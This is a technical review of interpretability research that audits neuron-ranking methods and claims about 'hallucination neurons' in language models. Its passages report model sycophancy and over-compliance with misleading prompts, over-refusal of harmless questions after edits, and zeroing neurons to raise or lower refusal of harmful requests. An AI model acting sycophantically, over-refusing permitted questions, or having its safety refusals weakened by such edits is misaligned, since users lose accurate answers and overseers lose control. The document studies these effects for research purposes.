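Ranking neurons by their column number gives the same list every time, so repeatability alone doesn't show that a ranking is good. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that some commonly used rankings are not much better than ranking by column number.

Eswar and colleagues use rows of weight matrices as their units and call them neuron rows. Each layer of the models they studied has seven matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP, and each row produces one number of its matrix's output. Setting a row to zero makes that number zero for every input. For two of the three MLP matrices, this has the same effect as zeroing an MLP neuron.

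In their test, a method ranks all the rows in a model, 1.4 million of them in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They zero the lowest-ranked 30% without retraining and measure perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is undecided between at each step. It is 10.6 for the intact model, and a model that guessed uniformly from its vocabulary would score about 128,000. If the method correctly identifies dispensable rows, perplexity should stay low.

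They compared five scoring methods, with random scores as a baseline. Weight size is the average absolute weight in a row. Wanda, a method from network pruning, multiplies weights by the typical size of their inputs. Mean activation is the average absolute output of the row. The other two methods trace the model's next-token prediction back to individual rows. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit for the output backwards through the network, and integrated gradients (IG) averages the output's sensitivity along a path from zero to the actual values. The table's last row gives the average of the LRP and IG ranks.

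| Method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Average overlap with the other four | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.42 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.41 | 139,874 |
| Weight size | uses no texts | 0.35 | about 1,050,000 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.20 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.15 | 830 |
| LRP and IG averaged | 0.945 | | 66 |

The second column shows how closely the scores from 8 texts match those from 128 texts that include the same 8. By this measure mean activation is almost perfectly repeatable, but removing the rows it ranks as least important leaves the model worse than uniform guessing. IG and LRP scores depend more on the sample of texts, but removing the rows they rank as least important does far less damage. With Wanda, using more texts made the result worse, raising perplexity from 197,000 with 8 texts to 360,000 with 128.

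The cause is probably scale, since mean activation mostly reflects how large a row's outputs usually are, and that hardly changes from one set of texts to the next. The ranking pools seven kinds of matrix whose outputs differ in size, so if one kind has small outputs, its rows can all rank near the bottom, however important they are to the model.

The third column applies Fan and colleagues' AvgOverlap to the overlaps that Eswar and colleagues report between the sets of attention rows each method would remove. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of 0.18. The three methods with the highest scores are the three that badly damage the model, and the two that do the least damage come last. In the attention rows of Qwen3-8B, the same calculation again ranks Wanda and mean activation first and IG last, although IG did the least damage there of the five. Weight size, Wanda and mean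 activation agree with one another because, despite their different formulas, all three reward rows with large outputs. Adding three more methods of the IG type would reverse the ranking without any change to the model.

IG and LRP were tested on the same thing they trace, next-token predictions on Wikipedia text. Scoring the rows on ordinary web text instead raised IG's perplexity from 98 to 206 and lowered LRP's from 830 to 732, so their advantage does not depend on a matching source of text. But LRP's advantage disappears on a set of eight multiple-choice and similar tasks, where the model averaged 29% correct with either LRP's or mean activation's lowest 30% removed. The intact model averaged 67%, and the model without IG's lowest 30% averaged 38%.

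Eswar and colleagues also zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked highest, and used the gap between the two perplexities as their overall measure of validity. This gap is unreliable because removing the top 30% destroys the model whichever method chose the rows, and the perplexities of destroyed models vary wildly. The damage from removing the lowest-ranked rows is a more reliable measure. In Qwen3-8B, mean activation has a gap eight times as large as LRP's, though it is clearly worse at identifying rows the model can do without.

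### When agreement helps

Averaging LRP and IG worked better than using either alone in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which suggests that agreement between two reasonably good methods is informative. Eswar and colleagues ran several controls to find out why.

In one control, LRP's ranks were averaged with a shuffled copy of IG's. Perplexity was 119, compared with 830 for LRP alone and 66 for the average with IG's real ranks. Most of the reduction in perplexity therefore came from mixing LRP with noise, and only the further drop from 119 to 66 required IG's real ranks. Anyone who reports that a combined ranking beats the rankings it combines should run this control.

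In another control, Eswar and colleagues kept the number of rows that each method removed from each layer but chose the rows within the layer at random. For IG, perplexity rose from 98 to 1,301, so its choice of rows within a layer matters a lot. For LRP, perplexity fell from 830 to 459, and in Qwen3-8B from 724 to 649. In this test, LRP was useful for deciding how many rows to remove from each layer, but its choice of particular rows did no better than chance. Eswar and colleagues do not draw this conclusion because they compare these controls only with the averaged ranking.

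Eswar and colleagues then separated the rows where LRP and IG agree from those where they differ. Removing the rows that both methods placed in their lowest 30% left perplexity at 10.7, practically the same as in the intact model. Removing the rows that only LRP placed there raised it to 28.0, and removing those that only IG placed there raised it to 28.3. Since 28 is lower than the 66 of the averaged ranking, they conclude that the rows on which the methods disagree carry the stronger signal, and they suggest "veto" rankings built from such rows.

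The sizes of the sets cast doubt on this. LRP's and IG's lowest 30% have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5, so they share about two thirds of their rows. Unless the sets were topped up, the shared set contains about 20% of all rows and each method's exclusive set about 10%, though Eswar and colleagues do not report the sizes. Removing the lowest 10% of the averaged ranking gives a perplexity of 16.2, which is better than 28. When equal numbers of rows are removed, the rows on which both methods agree appear to be safer to remove.

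Together with the result for Wanda and mean activation, this shows that the value of agreement depends on whether the methods share a fault. Two methods with different faults can correct each other, and the neurons they both pick are then better than either list. If the methods share a fault, the shared picks have it too, and the amount of overlap can't distinguish this case from the first.

### Different lists with the same effect

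Eswar and colleagues also looked for rows tied to refusing harmful requests. They used pairs of prompts, one harmful and one similar but harmless, and scored each row by how much it pushed the model towards opening words such as "Sure" and away from phrases such as "I must decline". A row ranked higher if it did this more for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones, and lower if it mattered for language in general. Then they zeroed the highest-ranked rows to make the model refuse more.

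In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing rows chosen by LRP, IG or their average raised refusals of requests involving hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model had refused 49% of the hate requests. Refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%. LRP's choice of rows mattered here, because zeroing random rows from the same layers did not have this effect. For hate, LRP's rows gave 81% refusals, while three random sets averaged 27%. For medical requests, the figures were 77% and 0.3%. Zeroing rows chosen by mean activation, the repeatable method, lowered refusals of hate requests from 49% to 12%.

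LRP and IG nevertheless selected mostly different rows. The top 1% of their rankings had a Jaccard overlap of 3 to 6% in all four models tested, compared with 0.5% by chance. Eswar and colleagues explain this as 3 to 6 shared rows in every hundred, confusing the two measures described above, but the correct figure is 6 to 11. Both lists produced refusal, although about nine tenths of the rows in each were missing from the other.

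They infer that many different sets of rows are enough to produce refusal, and they claim only that a good method finds one of them. Some of the effect that two lists share may come from damaging whatever normally keeps the model from refusing too much. Refusals on a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points for the hate and crime edits.

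None of the methods in this audit ranks neurons by a probe's weights, so the results don't directly show how well such a ranking would perform. Like mean activation, a probe ranking uses only recorded activations, not the model's output. Its list changes with the sample, as the LRP and IG lists do. As with the audited methods, a high rank correlation between two runs cannot replace an intervention test.

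### Tests with a planted answer

These comparisons are difficult because nobody knows the right list of neurons for grammatical number in BERT. For some networks, researchers can know the right list in advance because they built it in.

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024), Chang, Thomason and Jia used two benchmarks to test methods for finding the neurons that store memorised text. The first, INJ, plants new information in a chosen part of a model and checks whether a method can find that part. The second, DEL, has no known correct answer, so it removes the neurons a method picks and measures whether the model forgets a memorised text. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that methods from network pruning did well, especially Hard Concrete, which learns which units a network can switch off. Removing the neurons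 often damaged the model's memory of other texts too, so a method can find neurons that matter for a text but are not specific to it.

Some neurons have a known role without researchers planting one. For example, training an image classifier assigns each neuron in the final layer to one class. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, used such neurons to test the scores researchers use to match neurons with concepts. They scored every neuron-concept pair and checked whether the correct pairs ranked highest, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and guessing gets close to 0.

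| Score | Result on neurons with a known concept |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 |
| Average precision | 0.841 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.814 |
| AUROC | 0.765 |
| Difference in means | 0.695 |

The difference in means, which won Fan and colleagues' vote, is last in this table. One reason is that it barely changes when labels are missing. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 2% of words that belong to a concept and 0 on all others. If we delete half of the concept's labels at random, the difference in means only falls from 1 to 0.99, because the remaining labelled words still average 1 and the unlabelled words average almost 0. The correlation falls from 1 to 0.70. Oikarinen and colleagues ran this test on many neurons, and the difference in means often did not drop, so it has trouble distinguishing a concept from a narrower one. Another likely reason for its low rank is that it depends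 on a neuron's units.

These results only partly apply to neuron rankings. Oikarinen and colleagues look for the concept that fits a given neuron, while a ranking orders neurons by how well they fit a given concept. The problem with rare concepts is also much milder when classes are of equal size, as they are in many probing studies. The problem with units applies fully, because a ranking compares neurons with one another.

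Probe rankings would be easy to test on a transformer whose units have known jobs. Researchers can build one by writing a small program and translating it into the transformer's weights. Suppose ten of 768 neurons carry grammatical number and later layers read only those ten. A random top-10 list would contain 0.13 of them on average, so even three or four correct neurons would be well above chance. Researchers could also build two versions with a suppressor, one where a later layer uses it to cancel noise and one where no layer does. Comparing the list with the design would show how often a large weight on a suppressor reflects something the network does.

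Planting is a less reliable test in a trained language model. Later layers compute new versions of the planted information, so a probe on a later layer may correctly find it in neurons that nobody chose. The planted neurons may also be unusually easy to find, for instance if training only a few of them produces large activations. If the planted information is a memorised text, there is the further problem that a single text does not provide two classes of examples for a probe to separate. And if the network already had copies of the signal, a method that names the copies would score zero on the planted list, though changing them might change the output just as much. It therefore makes sense to run the intervention test on the same network as well.

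A ranking rule that misses ten planted neurons in a small, clean network is unlikely to do better in a language model. Even a rule that finds them may fail in a language model, where many neurons help represent each property and each neuron helps represent several.

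## A full audit of one claim: hallucination neurons

In December 2025, a research team reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's MLP neurons are enough to predict whether the model is hallucinating. They called these H-Neurons and reported that turning them up makes the model more willing to go along with false or misleading input. The team identified the neurons from the weights of a linear probe, so the earlier checks all apply. Four later studies have tested the idea on other models and questions.

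### How the team made the list

The team started from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers, and sampled ten responses to each question from the model. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly all ten times, with no responses such as "I don't know". GPT-4o then marked the answer itself in each response, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

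Each MLP neuron $j$ has an activation $z_j$. The network multiplies it by a fixed vector $d_j$ and adds the result to the output $h$ of its layer's MLP. The team scored a neuron by the length of what it adds, relative to the length of the whole output:

$$\text{CETT}_j=\frac{\lVert z_j\,d_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 10 scores 0.03. The score doesn't depend on the neuron's units. But it has no sign, so a neuron that pushes the hidden state in one direction on true answers and equally far in the opposite direction on false ones gets the same score on both. The score measures how much a neuron writes into the hidden state, not whether later layers use it, although the team describes it as a measure of causal efficacy.

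For each response, the study averaged every neuron's score over the answer words and, separately, over the remaining words. This gives two training examples per response, and only the answer words of false responses count as positive. The printed formula swaps the labels of true and false answers, but the intended labels are clear from the text. The design is careful, because a neuron that is active on all answers, or on all text in false responses, can't separate the classes.

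They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on all the neurons at once, 348,160 of them in Gemma 3 4B, and kept the neurons with positive weights. They chose the penalty that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the kept neurons suppressed. They included the TriviaQA accuracy to keep out neurons that the model needs for other purposes. The lists are very short, with about 9 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, 35 in Gemma 3 4B and 160 in Mistral-7B.

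### Detection, next to random neurons

The team trained the probes only on TriviaQA and tested them on four sets of questions. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into a search engine, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented things. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a probe on the H-Neurons, with the accuracy of a probe on equally many random neurons in brackets.

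| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
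| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The H-Neurons outperform random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, most by more than ten points. The exception is invented questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where the H-Neuron probe does worse than chance. The highest score for random neurons, 80.9%, is on invented questions in Mistral-7B. An invented question has no true answer, so a faithful response has to refuse or correct the question, and telling refusals from confident answers is probably easier than telling true answers from false ones.

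Random neurons are the right comparison, and they show that the ranking finds better neurons than chance does. But the comparison uses only one list length per model, so it can't show how widely the signal is spread across the network. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) varied the length in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They tested three medical language models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical questions, and counted a wrong answer as a hallucination. In each model, they chose the layer that best predicted wrong answers and ranked its neurons by how well each one predicted them alone.

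Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in lists of fewer than about 50, and the two performed equally well by about 300. In Llama, a probe on 500 random neurons from the layer's 14,336 reached an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the best probe and only 0.815 for a probe on the whole layer. Most H-Neuron lists are in the range where selection helps. A reader who sees only that range will easily conclude that the signal is in a few dozen neurons.

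Another part of the claim is that H-Neurons arise in pre-training, before instruction tuning. The team applied their probes, without retraining, to the untuned versions of the six models, and the AUROC was above 0.5 on all three question sets. They compared this with chance but not with random neurons, which also beat chance in the tuned models. The result is good evidence that the signal exists before tuning, but not that it is specific to these neurons.

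### Turning the neurons up and down

To test use, the team multiplied the activation of every H-Neuron by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They expected the neurons to drive what they call over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of the truth, and measured it on several benchmarks:

- FalseQA asks questions with a false premise, for example about the feathers of cats. A compliant model answers without correcting the premise.
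- FaithEval puts invented information in the prompt. A compliant model answers from that information instead of from what it knows.
- The sycophancy test asks a question, replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counts how often the model abandons a correct answer.

Another benchmark used harmful requests. Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$, by about 3.0 points per unit on average in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Some curves dipped in places, and Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy curve rose and then fell.

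None of these benchmarks measures what the probe learned to detect, a false answer to a plain factual question. FaithEval has another problem, since a model that answers from the text in its prompt may be doing what the prompt asks. The team used random neurons as a control for detection but not in the scaling experiments, so their curves alone can't show whether tripling the activations of any 35 neurons would have had the same effect.

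Nguyen's *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and added a control using random sets of neurons. The probe picked 38 neurons and reached 76.5% accuracy on unseen questions, close to the original 76.9%. According to Nguyen's *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, compliance on FaithEval rose by 2.09 points per unit of $\alpha$ with the H-Neurons and by 0.02 with random sets of 38. On FalseQA, it rose by 1.62 points per unit with the H-Neurons. The control used eight random sets for FaithEval and three for FalseQA, according to Nguyen's notes in *Progress — March 16–25*.

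That is the best evidence so far that the model uses these neurons for something. But the control has a weakness, and it follows from the score. Scaling neuron $j$ changes the MLP output by $(\alpha-1)z_jd_j$, and the length of that change relative to the output is

$$\frac{\lVert(\alpha-1)\,z_j\,d_j\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}=|\alpha-1|\cdot\text{CETT}_j .$$

So a neuron with a high score gets a large edit. An L1 probe tends to pass over neurons whose scores are always tiny, but a random draw will include many of them, and tripling their activations has almost no effect. The gap between 2.09 and 0.02 may therefore come partly from the size of the edits. Random sets matched on average CETT in each layer would control for this.

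The effect is also narrow. Of 1,000 FaithEval questions, 862 got the same verdict at every value of $\alpha$, so the change in the average came from the other 138. With the standard FaithEval prompt, the model increasingly wrote out the text of its answer where the scoring program expected a letter, and the number of responses the program couldn't parse rose from 9 to 150. At $\alpha=3$ the program scored compliance at 63.6%, and matching the text of the answers raised this to 72.1%. Without this correction, compliance would have appeared to fall.

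### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for claims that a behaviour is localised in a few neurons, and tried it on the claim about hallucination neurons. They fitted new L1 probes to Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions. Three of their five checks use only the probe's training data, and the table gives the threshold for concern for each.

| Check | Concern if | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
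|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unlisted one | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap of lists from five resampled training sets | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 list that is also in an L2 list of the same length | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Every entry raises a concern. For 19 of the 22 listed neurons, the probe left out another neuron that is highly correlated with the listed one, and an L1 penalty picks more or less arbitrarily among such near-copies. Chance doesn't explain correlations this high, because with 500 examples, the best match among 348,160 unrelated neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.2.

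Still, two neurons that correlate at 0.7 share only about half their variance, so one can't fully replace the other. The check also has no baseline. If most neurons in Gemma have a partner above 0.7, it will flag any list, good or bad. Running it on random neurons from the same layers would provide a baseline and take almost no compute.

The resampling result is not as bad as the threshold makes it look. For lists of equal length, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 means that two lists share about 64% of their neurons, and 0.69 means about 82%. Part of each list recurs across samples, and the rest changes.

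Comparing the L1 and L2 rankings adds the least, since a list that fails the correlation check will nearly always fail this one too. The comparison is also strict, because it requires ten neurons out of 348,160 to appear in another method's top ten. Checking whether the L1 neurons are in the top few hundred of the L2 ranking would show whether L2 ranks them slightly lower or far lower.

Overlap across datasets is another of the five checks, and a value near zero raises a concern. Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists share four neurons, compared with 0.0002 expected by chance. TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none. Three neurons from Gemma's TriviaQA list also appear in the BioASQ list of MedGemma, a medical version of the same model. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 is on both of those lists and on Gemma's BioASQ list. Cavus and colleagues propose ablating it on its own but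 did not run that experiment.

A ranking can also depend on where in the text researchers read the activations. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons once at the end of the prompt and once where the answer begins. The two top-50 lists shared at most three neurons, and fewer than one on average in Llama.

The size of the weights is no more dependable. In Nguyen's probe, the heaviest neuron had a weight of 12.17 and the next had 7.39. *Neuron 4288*, an appendix to the replication, tests whether the heaviest neuron is special. Alone, it reaches an AUROC of 0.590, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron. Zeroing its input to the probe lowers accuracy by one point. Under a stronger penalty it drops off the list, and under weaker ones it falls to fifth and then eleventh place. At the setting where it comes fifth, the probe gives positive weight to 219 neurons instead of 38. That is still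 fewer than one in a thousand, but the sparsity of the "sparse subset" depends heavily on the researcher's choice of penalty.

Cavus and colleagues say that their detection results exceed the original ones, but this doesn't follow because they compare different measures. Their gap is the AUROC minus 0.5 (0.811 − 0.5 on TriviaQA, for example), while the original gap is the accuracy of the H-Neurons minus that of random neurons. Their results do show that a handful of neurons can predict wrong answers well on BioASQ (AUROC 0.974), fairly well on TriviaQA (0.811) and poorly on NQ-Open (0.628).

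### Reading the intervention table

The remaining check compares an edit to the listed neurons with the same edit to random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds.

| Model and questions | No change | H-Neurons off | Random neurons | H-Neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 | 0.490 |
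| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.467 |

The H-Neurons paper concludes that suppressing H-Neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not reproduce. On TriviaQA, suppressing H-Neurons lowers accuracy by 2.4 points relative to the unedited model, and suppressing random neurons lowers it by 1.4. The effect specific to H-Neurons is therefore one point, or five answers in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing H-Neurons lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raises it by 1.8. That random change is twice as large as the H-Neuron effect and is a good measure of how noisy the experiment is.

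The significance tests do not show that suppressing the selected neurons has a larger effect than suppressing random ones. Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two conditions on the same questions by counting the answers that changed in each direction. They compared suppression with the unmodified model and got p < 0.001 on TriviaQA and p = 0.026 on BioASQ. They report no test of suppression against the random sets, and they give only one figure for the random baseline, without its spread.

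If these neurons made the model hallucinate, switching them off should produce more correct answers, but it produced fewer on both sets. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, which looks more like general disruption of the model than control over its truthfulness.

Two details of the set-up could explain this without refuting the original claim. The program that judged the answers counted every explicit refusal as wrong, so a model that became less compliant and more often admitted ignorance would score lower. Cavus and colleagues also kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, while the original team kept only those with positive weights. A negative weight marks a neuron that is more active on true answers, and switching such neurons off might well do harm. Reporting refusals separately and splitting the neurons by sign would show whether these details explain the result. Cavus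 and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the edit damaged the model's general abilities.

Two other studies looked for an effect on wrong answers and found almost none. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) scaled H-Neurons in three models on 200 held-out questions per subject. Zeroing them changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 points (p = 0.316), while random neurons changed it by about zero. Tripling the H-Neurons had no larger effect.

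Vankadaru and colleagues steered the neurons with the highest contribution scores and two directions that separate right from wrong answers. Steering the chosen neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. None of their 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of those tests had fewer than 50 wrong answers and so had little chance of detecting an advantage, but the tests with more wrong answers didn't show one either. Steering more strongly did not make the answers any more or less correct.

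### Why transfer fails in one study and works in another

Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether H-Neurons from one subject detect hallucinations in another. They used five models with three to eight billion parameters and six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They trained an L1 probe on each subject and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the probe's own subject and 0.563 on the others. The drop ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. They conclude that different subjects involve different populations of hallucination neurons.

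Cavus and colleagues found that every transfer they tried worked to some degree. Rows show the questions used for training, and columns show the questions used for testing.

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The average score is 0.83 on the diagonal and 0.73 off it, so transfer lowers the score here too, by about half as much as in the other study.

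The most likely reason for the difference is the form of the questions. All three sets in the table require a short factual answer in the model's own words, but in Vaddi and Vaddi's study only the general knowledge questions do. The law and science questions are multiple choice, the finance task is to choose one of three sentiment labels, and the moral and code tasks are two-way classifications. Few people would call it a hallucination when a model mistakenly labels harmless code as vulnerable.

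Fixed answer options also give a probe a shortcut. Suppose that a model's mistakes on code are mostly a wrong "yes" and its mistakes on moral questions mostly a wrong "no". A probe trained on code can score well by detecting "yes". On moral questions it will flag the correct answers as mistakes, and its AUROC will fall below 0.5. Vaddi and Vaddi found such reversals, the most extreme being an AUROC of 0.210 for a probe trained on code and tested on moral questions in the Nemotron model. They interpret this as evidence that hallucination mechanisms in the two subjects oppose each other. The shortcut is a simpler explanation, though nobody has tested it.

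Only law and science transferred fairly well to each other, at 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both need structured logical reasoning. But law and science are also the only two multiple-choice sets in the study, so their shared format may explain some of the transfer. Format can't explain everything, because the moral and code tasks are both two-way and do not transfer to each other. That comparison is weak evidence, though, because the probe barely detects errors in code (0.585).

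Vankadaru and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between four medical datasets, which helps to separate the effect of subject from that of format. Two of the datasets consist of exam questions, and two come from PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. Averaged over their four models, a probe scores 0.77 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.59 on the others, almost as large a drop as between law and code. The average is 0.72 between the two PubMedQA sets, 0.61 between the two exam sets, and 0.55 between an exam set and a PubMedQA set. Since all four datasets are medical, subject matter can't be the whole cause of the drop, and the kind of question seems to matter at least as much.

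Other differences probably contribute. Cavus and colleagues trained only on questions that the model got right or wrong ten times out of ten, which removes lucky guesses, while Vaddi and Vaddi labelled single answers. Vaddi and Vaddi also did not divide the neuron's contribution by the length of the MLP output vector, so their scores are less comparable across kinds of text. Some of their test sets are very small, with only 26 examples in Llama's test on moral questions. A better experiment would ask open factual questions about law, finance and science and label all the answers in the same strict way.

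Even a probe that transfers successfully may be useless for flagging individual hallucinations, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The BioASQ probe has an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA, but with its original threshold, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false answers) is 0.502, about the same as guessing. Using the probe on a new kind of question requires at least a new threshold, and setting one requires some labelled examples.

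### Which claims survive

The claim that hallucinations can be decoded from small sets of neurons holds for short factual questions. These sets predict wrong answers much better than random sets of the same size, and Nguyen reproduced the figure for Gemma almost exactly. However, a probe trained on trivia does not reliably detect errors in multiple-choice or classification tasks.

Only part of the list of hallucination neurons is repeatable. Resampling the training data replaces between a fifth and two fifths of the neurons, and using a new set of questions replaces most of them. The few that recur do so far more often than chance would predict. A researcher could fairly report those as a core set and the rest as one of many possible selections.

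Whether the network uses H-Neurons depends on the behavior. In Gemma 3 4B, scaling them changes how often the model accepts misleading context and false premises, and scaling random sets of neurons doesn't, though the doubt about the size of the edits still applies. The results for the other five models are curves without controls. Nobody has shown that editing H-Neurons makes a model state fewer falsehoods. Three attempts to change factual accuracy found either no effect or one that exceeded the effect of editing random neurons by a point or less.

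The claim that only these neurons matter fails. Most listed neurons are closely related to others that are not on the list, a looser penalty selects almost six times as many neurons, and in the medical models a few hundred random neurons do as well as the best ones.

The original team has a good defence because they never needed the last claim. They reported that a small subset of neurons predicts hallucination and that scaling it changes compliance, and an independent replication in one model reproduced both findings. For a detector, it doesn't matter whether another 38 neurons would have worked as well. They can also object that none of the critical studies followed their method. Cavus and colleagues kept weights of both signs and got lists of two to ten neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi used another score on other kinds of question, and Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons one at a time within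 a layer. The team also wrote that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

That defence applies better to the experiments than to the interpretation. The team chose an L1 penalty because they assumed that a sparse subset of neurons, rather than the whole network, drives hallucination, and they set its strength so that the subset would capture the full signal. An L1 probe returns a short list whether or not that assumption is true, so the list is no evidence for it, and the random sets of a few hundred neurons are evidence against it. The name "hallucination neurons" is based on the same assumption, but the best-supported effect of scaling these neurons is on whether the model defers to its prompt.

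Later work has begun to include some of these checks. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) applies the same contribution score to invented references in a model with 1.77 million MLP neurons. It uses different topics for the training and test references, selects a stable set of neurons, and then tests them by patching. Another set of neurons elsewhere in the network could also pass these checks.
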